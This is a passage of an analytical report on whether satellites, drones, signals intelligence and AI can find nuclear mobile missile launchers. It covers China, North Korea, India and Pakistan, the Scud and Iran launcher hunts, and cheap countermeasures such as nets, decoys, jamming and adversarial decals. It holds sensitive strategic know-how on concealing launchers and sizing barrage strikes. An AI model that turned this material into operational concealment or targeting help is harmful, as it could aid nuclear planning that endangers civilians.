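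The blogger pimpale goes further in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expecting that AI could automate most of the research and engineering for large satellite systems by the mid-2030s and cut the cost per satellite by orders of magnitude. This is speculation, but it shows that MacDonald's conclusion based on satellite costs is the one most likely to become outdated. MacDonald's other main conclusion, that cheap countermeasures could defeat the radars, does not depend on those costs.

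MacDonald (2023) argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford, that existing studies implicitly assume the defender operates its launchers badly, and that simple changes in operating practice already make mobile missiles survivable. The unsigned proposal makes nearly the same argument and outlines similar calculations, so it should not count as independent support for his view.

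### How much depends on the alert level?

Wu's 2020 model of China covers radar in less detail. It simulates a simplified nuclear exchange in which the enemy strikes first, and estimates how much of China's arsenal survives. In the model, China's mobile missiles leave their garrisons during a crisis for underground sites prepared in advance, and American sensors have several chances to find them on the way.

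*Is the Hunt Back On?* applied the model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force for 2035. In peacetime, very few of the mobile intercontinental missiles would survive an American strike in either year, unless China changed how it disperses them by 2035. Considerably more would survive on high alert. Even so, CSIS estimates that at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive a strike in the 2030s, despite the much larger force. The estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China is cautious in predicting how many warheads would work.

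The difference between peacetime and high alert is the most reliable part of this result, because an attacker knows where the garrisons are and has to search for everything else. The figure of 22 is much less certain. The re-run takes its chances of detection from Wu's study and does not simulate the satellites and drones that would have to achieve them. If those chances were too high by half, many more launchers would survive.

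A poor survival rate may still be enough to deter. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each, the size CSIS assumes, would devastate American cities. Even with these results, CSIS considers damage limitation against China a very difficult mission, partly because the United States would have to keep many warheads in reserve for Russia.

### From China to North Korea

Alert status also matters in North Korea, since launchers in a known base are vulnerable in any country. If anything, it matters more there than in China, because North Korea has fewer bases and enemy weapons can reach them sooner. CSIS also notes that the United States has shown it can block access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons, which puts tunnels at some risk even after the launchers have left their garrisons.

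The chances of finding dispersed launchers are different in North Korea than in China, and much of the difference favours the attacker. North Korea is about one-eightieth the size of China, and its largest launchers have few roads to choose from. Suppose it had ten intercontinental launchers moving, each on a single road. With a 20-minute delay, the United States would need about 50 warheads to barrage them all. It would probably fire them from submarines, because missiles from the American mainland would fly over Russia on their way to North Korea. Pimpale estimates that submarine-launched missiles fired from near an enemy's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. With a total delay of ten minutes, 30 warheads would be enough. The United States could spare that many much more easily than the hundreds it might need against China.

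The short-range missiles would be much harder to cover. If 50 launchers could move freely for 20 minutes, their circles would add up to 28,000 km², nearly a quarter of North Korea, and covering them would take 1,000 warheads. After 40 minutes the circles would add up to 112,000 km², almost the area of the whole country. Many would overlap, so the attacker would need fewer warheads than that total implies, but would still in effect be bombarding the entire country. South Korea, whose capital is close to the border, would be unlikely to welcome such a plan. The realistic options are to hit these launchers before they leave their bases or to hunt them with conventional weapons.

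Short distances help the attacker, but less than one might expect. A ballistic missile takes about four minutes to fly 300 km. In that time a launcher can drive 2.7 km, far beyond the reach of a conventional warhead, so the missile will hit only a launcher that has not moved away. An aircraft that arrives five minutes after the last sighting has to search a circle of 35 km². That is a small area for a pilot or a drone with good radar to search, provided the launcher has not reached a tunnel.

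An attacker could probably win control of the air much more easily over North Korea than over China, but the first attacks on air defences would warn every missile crew. To achieve surprise, the attacker would have to begin with satellites, stand-off aircraft and perhaps a few stealthy drones. The continuous watch that would make tracking easiest is therefore harder to maintain just before a first strike than once the war has started.

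### India and Pakistan

An Indian attack on Pakistan's launchers would involve even shorter distances but much longer coverage gaps. Three of Pakistan's garrisons lie within 150 km of the border, a distance an aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers in ten minutes. Ballistic missiles and supersonic cruise missiles are faster. If the launchers are in their garages, India can reach them almost at once.

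India has been buying the sort of weapons such an attack would require. The political scientists Clary and Narang found that since 2003 India has spent heavily on surveillance, missile defences and accurate missiles that it can fire quickly, beyond what it needs for retaliation alone. They also recorded a growing number of statements by serving and retired officials that pre-emptive attacks on Pakistan's nuclear forces would be permissible and useful. A review of their work, South Asian Voices' *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation*, mentions a shift to solid-fuelled missiles that are kept in canisters and guided in the last part of their flight to improve accuracy. These improvements matter most against fixed targets, such as garrisons, bunkers and tunnel entrances.

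Fast weapons matter far less after Pakistan has dispersed its launchers. Even if India's satellites could view each part of Pakistan every two hours, as South Korea's can with North Korea, a launcher that left just after one pass could be 80 km away before the next. If India then cut a missile's flight time from ten minutes to three, the time from last sighting to impact would fall from 130 minutes to 123, and the area where the launcher could be would shrink by only about 10%.

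BTTN, a Pakistani research organisation, worries that Indian hypersonic weapons would put the land and air parts of Pakistan's nuclear force at risk. The concern is reasonable for air bases, storage sites and launchers in garrison. But drones near the border and the 52 surveillance satellites that India plans are a greater threat to dispersed launchers than faster missiles are.

Barrage attacks are not a serious option for India. They would take five warheads for each of Pakistan's estimated 126 launchers, or 630 in total, even if each launcher kept to one road and had last been seen only 20 minutes earlier. India's arsenal is thought to be only slightly larger than Pakistan's 170 warheads. To disarm Pakistan, India would need to strike before the launchers dispersed or destroy the warheads before they reached the launchers. South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia*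 predicts that mobile missiles will become harder to protect as sensors spread, which would benefit states with more resources. For India, that prediction depends on satellites that are mostly not yet in orbit.

### Why the models disagree

In all of the models, launchers have little protection if they are still in known garrisons when the attack comes. The tracking studies also find that optical satellites can't track launchers on their own, and that radar or aircraft would have to cover nights and cloudy days. They differ mainly on what happens after the launchers have dispersed.

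More satellites would settle only part of that disagreement, because the answer also depends heavily on how the crews behave. If 20 launchers move around North Korea without regard to the sensors, the 97% coverage of its roads leaves an average of 0.6 launchers out of view at any moment. If the crews know which 3% of the roads is hidden and when, and move only there, all 20 can be out of view. Lieber and Press's conclusion depends on crews behaving roughly as in the first case, and MacDonald's depends on them behaving roughly as in the second.

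Real crews are probably somewhere in between. They can predict a satellite's orbit and find a ridge on a map, but they can't predict where a stealthy drone will be. They may also have to move at a bad time because they are ordered to or their hiding place is attacked. Peacetime exercises don't show how well they would manage with aircraft overhead.

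## What happened when air forces hunted mobile launchers in war?

During six weeks of air war in early 1991, Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The American-led coalition feared that Israeli retaliation would drive out its Arab members, so it put great effort into finding the launchers, with little success. Israel had more success against Iranian launchers in June 2025. In 2026 the United States and Israel hunted Iranian launchers together for almost six weeks, and the two countries still disagree about the result.

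### The Scud hunt of 1991

American intelligence estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, a number the Pentagon later thought was probably too low. Rosenau (2001), in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, reports that the crews dispersed before the bombing began, hid in gullies and under highway bridges, and put out realistic decoys, some made in East Germany. They had also cut the time needed to set up and fire a Scud to less than 30 minutes, compared with up to 90 for Soviet crews. On the first night, coalition aircraft bombed fixed launch sites that turned out to be decoys.

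The coalition then kept aircraft circling over the areas from which Iraq was firing, hoping to catch launchers just after a launch. Poor weather made the launchers harder to find, over 80% of the launches took place at night, and the aircraft's sensors could hardly distinguish a launcher from a truck. Aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions but located the target precisely enough to attack it on only eight. These figures come from the Pentagon's post-war study by Keaney and Cohen (1993), excerpted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a launcher could be five miles (8 km) away ten minutes after firing. That left a pilot about 200 km² to search. British and American special forces also searched western Iraq, an area nearly two-thirds the size of North Korea. When a British team found a target, strike aircraft took 50 minutes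 or more to hit it.

Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The total was nearly three times the number Iraq was thought to have. Keaney and Cohen could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. They concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers. Commanders publicly counted only 16 mobile launchers destroyed, but that figure was not confirmed either. Iraq said the coalition had hit none, and Time reported no evidence to disprove this. After the war, United Nations inspectors found 19 mobile launchers by one account and ten by another. Rosenau thinks the higher figure may include parts.

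Iraq did fire less often after the first week of the war, with launches falling from 4.7 missiles a day to an average of 1.5 a day over the remaining 36 days. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *New Strategy May Bring End to Scud Threat* reported that American officials felt they were winning, but launches increased again in the final week. Rosenau doubts that the ground teams contributed much to the decline. They searched only the west, where crews fired at Israel, yet after the first week Iraq fired at about the same rate from the south, which the teams did not enter, as from the west. This comparison can't show whether the air patrols helped, because aircraft patrolled both areas.

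*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, draws on a 1996 study by Mark Kipphut, an American colonel, to show that planners had been warned. In a flight test before the war, crews had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates. Kipphut compared the Scud hunt with the Allied bombing of Germany's V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets of the Second World War. The Allies bombed 96 fixed launch sites so heavily that the Germans used at most two of them. But the Germans moved to small, well-hidden sites and averaged just over 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944.

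### Is the Scud hunt the wrong comparison?

Long and Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to an attack on nuclear forces. The United States had barely studied the Scud force before the war and did not know its launch sites or hiding places, whereas it would watch an enemy's nuclear missiles for years. Iraqi crews also took their orders by landline and courier, which left the Americans few signals to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a government would control nuclear missiles this way, because these methods are slow and tie launchers to telephone lines or agreed meeting points.

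Scuds were also small, weighing less than half as much as the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile. The coalition hunted them with conventional bombs, which need a precise aim point. Its pilots took few risks, because the Scuds threatened the alliance more than they threatened American lives. An attacker trying to save his own cities would accept heavier losses and might use nuclear weapons.

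Long and Green prefer to study the American effort against Soviet mobile missiles in the 1980s. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles targetable. Satellites could locate a radio transmitter only to within several kilometres, but the content of its messages could be more useful. If a crew reported that it was at "Location XYZ" while a satellite photographed a launcher in a certain clearing, analysts who could read the code would know where to look the next time a crew reported that location. Over several years they could map most of the places the launchers used. The Air Force also studied how to aim at new positions quickly, and a 1988 analysis found that it could retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes.

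How well this worked is still mostly secret. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on mobile missiles, and censors blacked out both. The best public evidence is that American satellites located the rail-mobile SS-24 by intercepting its radio traffic, but one source for this is a Russian officer who was relying on the Western press. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but predicted that critics would object to how often Long and Green write "likely" and "could have". Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

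The programme aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile force, so even complete success would have fallen well short of disarming the Soviet Union. Against 20 launchers, that rate would leave five to ten. This would be worthwhile as damage limitation, but a disarming strike requires about a 99% chance of destroying each launcher.

Long and Green's argument about size applies to North Korea's intercontinental launchers but not to its short-range ones, or to most of Pakistan's. Their argument about preparation applies more widely, and they had some evidence for it from conventional war. Israel destroyed most of the longest-range rockets held by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah on the first day of their 2006 war. The group's shorter-range rockets, which were much smaller than Scuds, survived.

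### Israel's hunt in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the war lasted 12 days. After four days the Israeli military said it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force (Ukrinform's *Israel claims it destroyed third of Iran’s ballistic missile launchers*). At the end of the war it estimated that it had destroyed about 250, or two-thirds, and that around 100 were left (JINSA's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025)).

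All these figures come from the side doing the bombing, and they don't quite agree. Israel National News reported that the same 250 launchers were 55% of the force, which implies that Iran began with about 450, not 375. Some senior Israeli officers put the share destroyed at around 50%. Before the war ended, The Jerusalem Post suggested that the claim of a third had been too optimistic.

The fall in Iranian fire is better documented, because Israel could count the missiles that arrived. Iran fired more than 370 in the first four days, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025), and about 500 in the whole war. The rate therefore fell from over 90 a day in the first four days to about 16 a day over the rest of the war. Salvos shrank from 40 or more missiles at the start to five or fewer in the last two days (BESA Center's *The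 Israel–Iran War*). Iran had reportedly planned to answer the attack with 1,000 missiles but had fired only about 200 by the second day. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Fortune (2025), attributed the shortfall to destroyed and damaged launchers and silos. Israel thought Iran still had 1,000 to 1,500 missiles at the end of the war, so Iran had not run out.

Israel had two advantages that the coalition lacked or did not exploit in 1991. According to CSIS, it had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It could also keep drones over the launch areas, because its aircraft had struck Iran's best air defences in 2024 and won control of the air within days in June 2025. Dozens of drones then searched for launchers and passed targets to fighter jets. Iran had kept many launchers in tunnels, and Israel sealed the entrances or hit the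 vehicles as they came out. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* concludes that the tunnels protected what was inside them but failed as a way of basing missiles, because Iran did not disperse the launchers early enough.

In most of the videos that the Israeli military chose to release, the launchers still had their missiles on board when they were hit. That looks like a clear improvement on 1991, when aircraft usually arrived after the launch, but the selected videos may not be representative of all the strikes.

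Israel estimated that Iran had around 100 launchers left at the end of the June war, but 470 to 500 when the next war began eight months later. Iran may have built, repaired or dug out nearly 400 launchers in that time, about 50 a month. Atashjameh (2025), in *Ballistic Missile Launchers*, makes this plausible by explaining that Iran builds them on ordinary commercial trucks, from parts made at many sites. Israel may also have overestimated how many it destroyed, or the two totals may cover different kinds of launcher. Replacement matters a great deal in a long conflict like this one, but would matter much less in a nuclear war that was over within hours.

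Earlier in 2025 the United States had bombed the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that also fires mobile missiles. According to FPRI, it carried out more than 1,000 strikes in 70 waves and spent over $1 billion before the Trump administration decided the campaign was too expensive. FPRI does not say how many launchers the strikes destroyed. American sources later told CNN that Iranian crews who fired and moved on were hard to track, much as the Houthis had been.

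### The conflicting counts of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began on 8 April. Their estimates of Iran's launchers differ widely.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | About 160 of 500 launchers still operational | Mobile and fixed; a third destroyed, a third disabled |
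| Mid-March | Two Western assessments | 60% destroyed | Not stated |
| About 19 March | Two Israeli military sources | 60% or 75% of about 470 lost | Destroyed or "neutralized" |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | May include buried launchers |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% operational | Leaves out buried and inaccessible launchers |
| 7 May | CIA | About 75% retained | Mobile launchers |
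| 12 May | US intelligence | About 70% retained | Mobile launchers |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from launchers that were disabled but not destroyed. Vilches Arguello, in *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, explains that when Israel said in March that Iran had lost two-thirds of its launchers, it was counting a third that it had destroyed and a third that it had damaged too badly to use. An analyst who subtracted only the destroyed launchers would find that Iran still had two-thirds, which is close to the American estimates of May.

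The two estimates from early April differ in the same way. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that the American figure may include launchers trapped underground, whereas the Israeli one leaves them out. If that explains the whole gap, 25 to 30% of Iran's launchers, or 125 to 150 out of 500, were buried or cut off. Similarly, in late March the United States was certain of having destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles, and thought another third was damaged or buried (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*).

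The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it often sealed the tunnel entrances to Iran's missile sites instead of destroying the sites. Launchers trapped inside could be used again once Iran dug them out. American and Israeli aircraft also attacked the bulldozers that Iran sent to clear the entrances. By early May, a month into the ceasefire, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

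Digging out buried launchers does not fully explain the difference. If Iran had recovered every one, Israel's 20 to 25% would have risen only to the American 50%, not to 70 or 75%. Iran may also have repaired damaged launchers or built new ones, or American analysts may have revised their earlier estimate. The May figures cover only mobile launchers, which may also account for part of the difference.

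Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate on 14 May that the press reports were "not accurate", but he gave no figure of his own. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimates that Iran lost roughly half its launchers and a third to half of its ballistic missiles. FDD, a Washington institute, favours further strikes on Iran, but its criticism of the counts is useful. Nobody had a firm pre-war total to subtract from, Israel tends to count only missiles that can reach Israel, and The New York Times' 70% figure for missiles included both ballistic and cruise missiles.

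In November, American intelligence still had low confidence in its estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026)). Iran can make new missiles, so this estimate does not show how many the bombing destroyed. But the top of the range was two-thirds higher than the bottom, even though two of the world's best-equipped intelligence services had been watching the country closely for most of the year.

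### Suppressing launches

The attackers had more success reducing Iran's fire. The Jerusalem Post reported that missile attacks on Israel fell from around 100 a day to around 20, and then to four or five on some days. On 19 March the American defence secretary said ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90%.

The loss of launchers explains only part of the fall in launches. If half the launchers survived and launches fell by 90%, the surviving launchers fired, on average, at a fifth of their earlier rate. Even if only 20 to 25% were usable, as Israel thought, those launchers fired on average at no more than half their earlier rate. In 1991 the daily launch rate fell by about two-thirds, although nobody could confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher.

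Crews who expect an attack spend more time hiding and moving, and find it harder to fire many missiles at once. Military planners call this *suppression*. Iran may also have fired less for other reasons. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests the killing of senior leaders disrupted command at first and Iran later became more careful with its remaining missiles and launchers. Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Iran might be preserving launchers by relying more on drones (The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026)).

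An attacker can't easily tell a suppressed launcher from a destroyed one, because neither is firing. The Israeli military described an area around water infrastructure that had been quiet for most of the first three weeks, until a missile crew emerged and fired at Israel. An attacker who judged success by the launch rate would have assumed that crew was out of action for good.

Suppression still helps a country with missile defences. FPRI counts 50 to 60 impacts in Israel from about 500 missiles in June 2025, and attributes the low number partly to small, poorly coordinated salvos. If one missile in ten gets through, an average of four will land from a salvo of 40, but only one from every two salvos of five. That is a large improvement if the warheads are conventional, but if they are nuclear, a salvo of five would still have a 41% chance of landing at least one.

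### What did machine analysis contribute?

These wars provide limited evidence about AI. The Pentagon's total for strikes made with Maven's help does not list launchers separately, and the launcher counts do not separate the vehicles found by software from those found by pilots, analysts or agents. Reports that Israeli drones passed targets to jets in 2025 do not make clear whether a person or a program recognised the launchers. The Pentagon has not published any results from its launcher-tracking programmes.

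According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day. Aircraft and crews needed rest, and the original target list had probably run low. Adding new targets takes time because someone must identify each one, check the identification and plan the attack. Software can speed up at least the first step. Yet in a week of heavy bombing in early March, Israel's estimate of the share of launchers lost rose only from 60% to about two-thirds, or by about 33 launchers out of 500. These figures are indirect evidence that finding the remaining launchers was still slow, whatever the software added.

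At least part of the improvement since 1991 did not depend on AI. Drones that can stay over a valley for hours, more accurate weapons and Israel's agents inside Iran would all have helped without it. Bracken expected the major powers to use the hunt for mobile missiles to test combining AI with their other technologies. If they did so over Iran, they have good reason not to publish the results.

### From Iran to a nuclear-armed enemy

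The most important measure of a disarming strike is how much the victim can still fire in the first hours. Israel had prepared for years and achieved surprise in June 2025, yet Iran fired more than 100 missiles in the first day. In 2026 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. A nuclear-armed state could retaliate with a small fraction of that number.

The attrition rates lead to the same conclusion. In 2025, Israel claimed to have put a third of the launchers out of action after four days. An enemy with 20 launchers that lost the same share would still have about 13. By Israel's most favourable estimate for 2026, five weeks of bombing by two air forces left 20 to 25% of launchers operational, or four to five out of 20. If each of the 20 launchers independently had an 80% chance of being put out of action, the chance of losing all of them would be only about 1%.

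But an attack on a nuclear force would differ from these campaigns in ways that help the attacker. The United States and Israel were also bombing leaders, air defences, factories and ships, and they could leave launchers for later because Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, they would attack the launchers first, using the bunker-busters they had saved and perhaps nuclear weapons. The area to search could also be much smaller. Iran is about three times the size of France and nearly 14 times the size of North Korea.

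Other differences help the defender. Iranian crews could stay underground and save their missiles for later, since their government would survive a slow response. Nuclear crews who expected to lose their launchers would have a strong reason to fire first, and FPRI expects North Korea to disperse early after seeing what happened to Iran. FPRI considers North Korea's air defences as bad as Iran's or worse, but attacking them would still warn the missile crews. India would have trouble winning control of the air because Pakistan has a modern air force. Israel's agents took years to get into position in Iran, and an attacker could not count on having agents in a country as closed as North Korea.

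## Does AI help the side that hides or the side that seeks?

A missile crew that expects a search can make each kind of sensor less useful, often for far less than the sensor cost. The searcher can respond by using more kinds of sensor, or information that does not come from watching launchers. AI can help both sides, because the crew can test its disguises with the same kind of software that the searcher uses to recognise launchers.

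### Hiding from cameras and radar

Decoys, or dummy launchers, protect real launchers just as North Korea's conventional launchers protect its nuclear ones, by giving the attacker more targets than he can hit. A painted wooden decoy can fool an ordinary camera, but radar may reveal that it isn't metal, and an infrared camera may reveal that it has no warm engine. Software that follows vehicles for weeks may also flag a launcher that never moves and has no support trucks. Decoys that pass all these tests cost more, though still much less than real launchers.

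A state can also disguise a launcher as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that weighed about as much as a normal truckload and whose launcher looked from outside like a common semi-trailer truck. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished these trucks from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet highways. Better recognition software would not have helped, because the images contained no difference for it to learn. The attacker would have needed another clue, such as where the truck was parked at night.

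A missile launcher disguised as an ordinary lorry has to be about the size of one, which limits the size of the missile. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the launcher of China's DF-31 was 2.5 metres wide and 18 metres long and weighed 55.7 tonnes with its missile. Chinese rules for such trucks set a standard width of 2.5 metres and a weight of about 56 tonnes, and banned anything longer than 18 metres. Li suspects that China accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the missile could use ordinary roads. North Korea's eleven-axle launchers are much too large to pass for lorries, but a launcher for short-range missiles might pass for one.

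Nets hide a vehicle's outline from cameras, and nets containing metal can also confuse radar. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that MacDonald has proposed covering stretches of road with netting. The attacker sees a launcher go under the netting but doesn't know where it has stopped. If netting cost $10 per square metre, covering 100 km of road ten metres wide would cost $10 million, roughly the price of one or two small commercial radar satellites. Poles, repairs and snow would add to the cost.

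Jamming spoils a radar image with radio noise. Even a fairly weak jammer can drown out the echoes around it, because its signal travels only one way while the radar's must reach the ground and return. But jamming alerts the attacker that something nearby may be worth hiding. The defender would have to jam many empty places too, and save the jammers for a crisis so that the attacker could not study them in peacetime.

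### Staying off the air and out of view

The simplest defence against radio interception is not to transmit. Crews can use landlines or laser links instead, or send very short bursts on changing frequencies. But Bracken points out that an enemy who sees soldiers burying cable for landlines learns where the launchers may go in wartime.

Crews can also hide real messages among false ones. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to make decoy transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. With 100 decoys per real transmitter, only about 1% of the positions an attacker found would be genuine. Here AI favours the hider, because false traffic is easier to generate than to check.

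Avoiding commercial satellites is cheap. LaFoy's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a system that predicted when commercial camera satellites could see North Korea's Sinpo naval base, using public orbit data and hardware costing less than $1,000. The system counted the base as visible whenever a satellite could point its camera there. LaFoy estimates that an analyst who spent a week learning the software could set up a similar system in about a weekend. Military satellites are harder to avoid because they can change orbit and their operators do not publish what the satellites can see.

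### Patterns that fool image classifiers

An *adversarial input* is designed to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The designer usually works with a copy of the model, repeatedly adjusting a pattern to lower the model's confidence that an image contains a vehicle. If the pattern is printed and fixed to a truck's roof, the software might miss a truck that a person would see at once.

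In most published successes, the researchers pasted the pattern into an existing digital image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their patterns to colours their printer could reproduce. In simulation, the patterns raised the failure rate of four vehicle detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with a control decal of the same size. A test with printed decals showed no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12% success rate predicted by the simulation.

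Other results are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that deceived an overhead detector with patches on and near cars, and another that found such attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles the whole vehicle to match its surroundings, and reports that this also works on unfamiliar detectors and in the physical world.

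Such patterns are less useful against satellites. In the images Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, the same decal would be fewer than seven pixels across and lose most of its detail. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates such an attack on radar target recognition using metal reflectors, nobody had physically demonstrated one by late 2025. A missile force would also have to guess which model the enemy uses. An ordinary net is probably a better choice, since it also hides the truck from human analysts.

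### What can North Korea and Pakistan afford?

The table gives rough judgements of cost, since neither country publishes what it spends on hiding its launchers.

| Countermeasure | Works mainly against | Money and skill needed | Main burden on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Cameras, and radar if well made | Low to moderate | Crews and fuel to move them |
| Disguise as an ordinary truck | All imaging sensors | High, because it may need a new missile | Smaller missile, fewer visible guards |
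| Nets and covers | Cameras and some radar | Low | Slower to leave and fire |
| Radar jamming | Imaging and moving-target radar | Moderate to high | Draws attention to the area |
| Radio silence and landlines | Radio interception | Low, but cables take time to lay | Headquarters may lose touch with crews |
| False transmissions | Radio interception | Low to moderate | Crews must recognise real orders |
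| Moving between satellite passes | Satellites in known orbits | Very low for commercial satellites, high for military ones | Little time to move |
| Patterns that fool classifiers | Particular image-recognition models | Cheap to print, hard to design | Possible false confidence |

North Korea can afford the measures that rely mainly on labour, such as nets, simple decoys and buried cable. Disguise would help it less, because a disguised launcher needs other lorries to hide among and North Korea has few. Pakistan has far more traffic, so a short-range launcher disguised as a goods lorry would be hard to pick out.

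Pakistan and North Korea would probably need foreign help with advanced jammers and radar-absorbing materials. They would also need help to check their camouflage, because only a radar image can show whether a net hides a launcher from radar. Pakistan could ask China for such images or try to buy them, but sanctions leave North Korea with fewer suppliers. Lalwani also mentions attacking satellites to open gaps in coverage. Neither country has tested an anti-satellite weapon, and using one would be highly provocative.

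Many of the cheap measures for hiding mobile missiles make the force harder to command. A crew at a fixed silo needs only the order to fire. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a mobile crew also needs instructions on where, when and how to move, and new aiming data each time its position changes. Bracken argues that headquarters has to choose the routes because junior officers are unlikely to know when enemy satellites will pass. Radio silence can therefore cut crews off from the information they need to stay hidden.

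Storing warheads apart from missiles makes radio silence harder to maintain, because the warheads' guards usually report through their own chain of command and have to meet the launcher at the right place and time. If Pakistan still stores its warheads this way, radio silence would hamper it more than a state that keeps complete weapons on its launchers. Disguise also conflicts with security, because a lorry with a column of armed guards does not look ordinary, and Pakistan could hardly send a nuclear weapon out with a light escort when militants have attacked its military bases.

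Practice reduces these problems, but exercises are expensive and Bracken expects states with mobile missiles to economise on them. He thinks crews learn most from the first few exercises. Inexperienced crews will get lost or stuck more often and then radio for help, which gives away their position. But exercises also let the enemy observe the force, so a state has to choose between inexperienced crews and a more predictable force. Having a few missiles out of action would matter much more to a state with 20 to 100 of them than it would have to the United States during the Cold War, when it had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

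### The searcher's reply

Bracken responds to these countermeasures by looking beyond the launcher. He borrows the term "touchpoint" from marketing, where it means any contact between a company and a customer, and applies it to any contact between an intelligence service and a missile force. His diagram shows 20 kinds of touchpoint, only four of which existed in the Cold War. The newer ones can reveal a guard, a supply truck or a repair crew even if the launcher is under a net.

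*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken 2026) compares AI-enabled tracking of mobile missiles to the phone apps that American car insurers offer in exchange for a discount. The app records speed, braking, routes and left turns. The insurer learns how the customer usually drives and can tell when a teenager has taken the wheel. Similar records of a missile unit might reveal that it is starting to disperse.

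Phones are an obvious source of location data, because a soldier's phone may be close to his launcher. The Intercept (2022) reported on a sales demonstration by Anomaly Six, an American company that claimed to track billions of devices. The company showed the movements of Russian troops along the Ukrainian border and the positions of Chinese submarines. It also found 183 phones that had been at both CIA and National Security Agency headquarters.

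Pakistan is much more exposed to this kind of tracking than North Korea. North Korea had about 5 million mobile phones in 2019, according to Bracken, but ordinary users have almost no access to the global internet, so commercial location data would be scarce. An intelligence service could still try to break into the phone network. Bracken also notes that the Chinese company Huawei built and services nearly all the equipment linking Pakistan's security cameras, and that researchers have found remote-access channels in some of it. An intruder could use the cameras to count military trucks on the few roads leading from a garrison.

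A government can confiscate its soldiers' phones, although Bracken doubts that every young conscript would obey. If all of a unit's phones went silent on the same evening, that would be a warning, but it would not show where the launchers went. Shutting down a whole mobile network would protect more people but could paralyse the government's own communications.

Informants can reveal secrets that camouflage nets cannot hide, such as a list of hiding places or the code for a decoy transmission. They can also sabotage equipment. Bracken suggests that agents could stage a traffic accident at an important junction to delay a convoy and listen to the calls that follow. Such operations take years to prepare, and one arrest might expose the whole network just before an attack.

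Even many sources together may miss some launchers. Suppose countermeasures cut each source's chance of locating a given launcher to 30%. Five independent sources would together locate it 83% of the time:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

For 20 launchers, the chance of locating all of them would still be only about 2.5%. The attacker would need 15 independent sources to raise it to 90%. Bracken lists more than 15, but they are far from independent. A crew that sits in a tunnel without phones avoids satellites, drones, cameras and phone trackers at once, so the attacker has to depend on informants or on what the attacker already knew.

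Bracken's argument is strongest for peacetime and the first hours of a dispersal, when many people and vehicles are moving and old routines still apply. It is weaker for a small unit that has already reached a tunnel stocked with everything it needs.

### Untested algorithms and untested countermeasures

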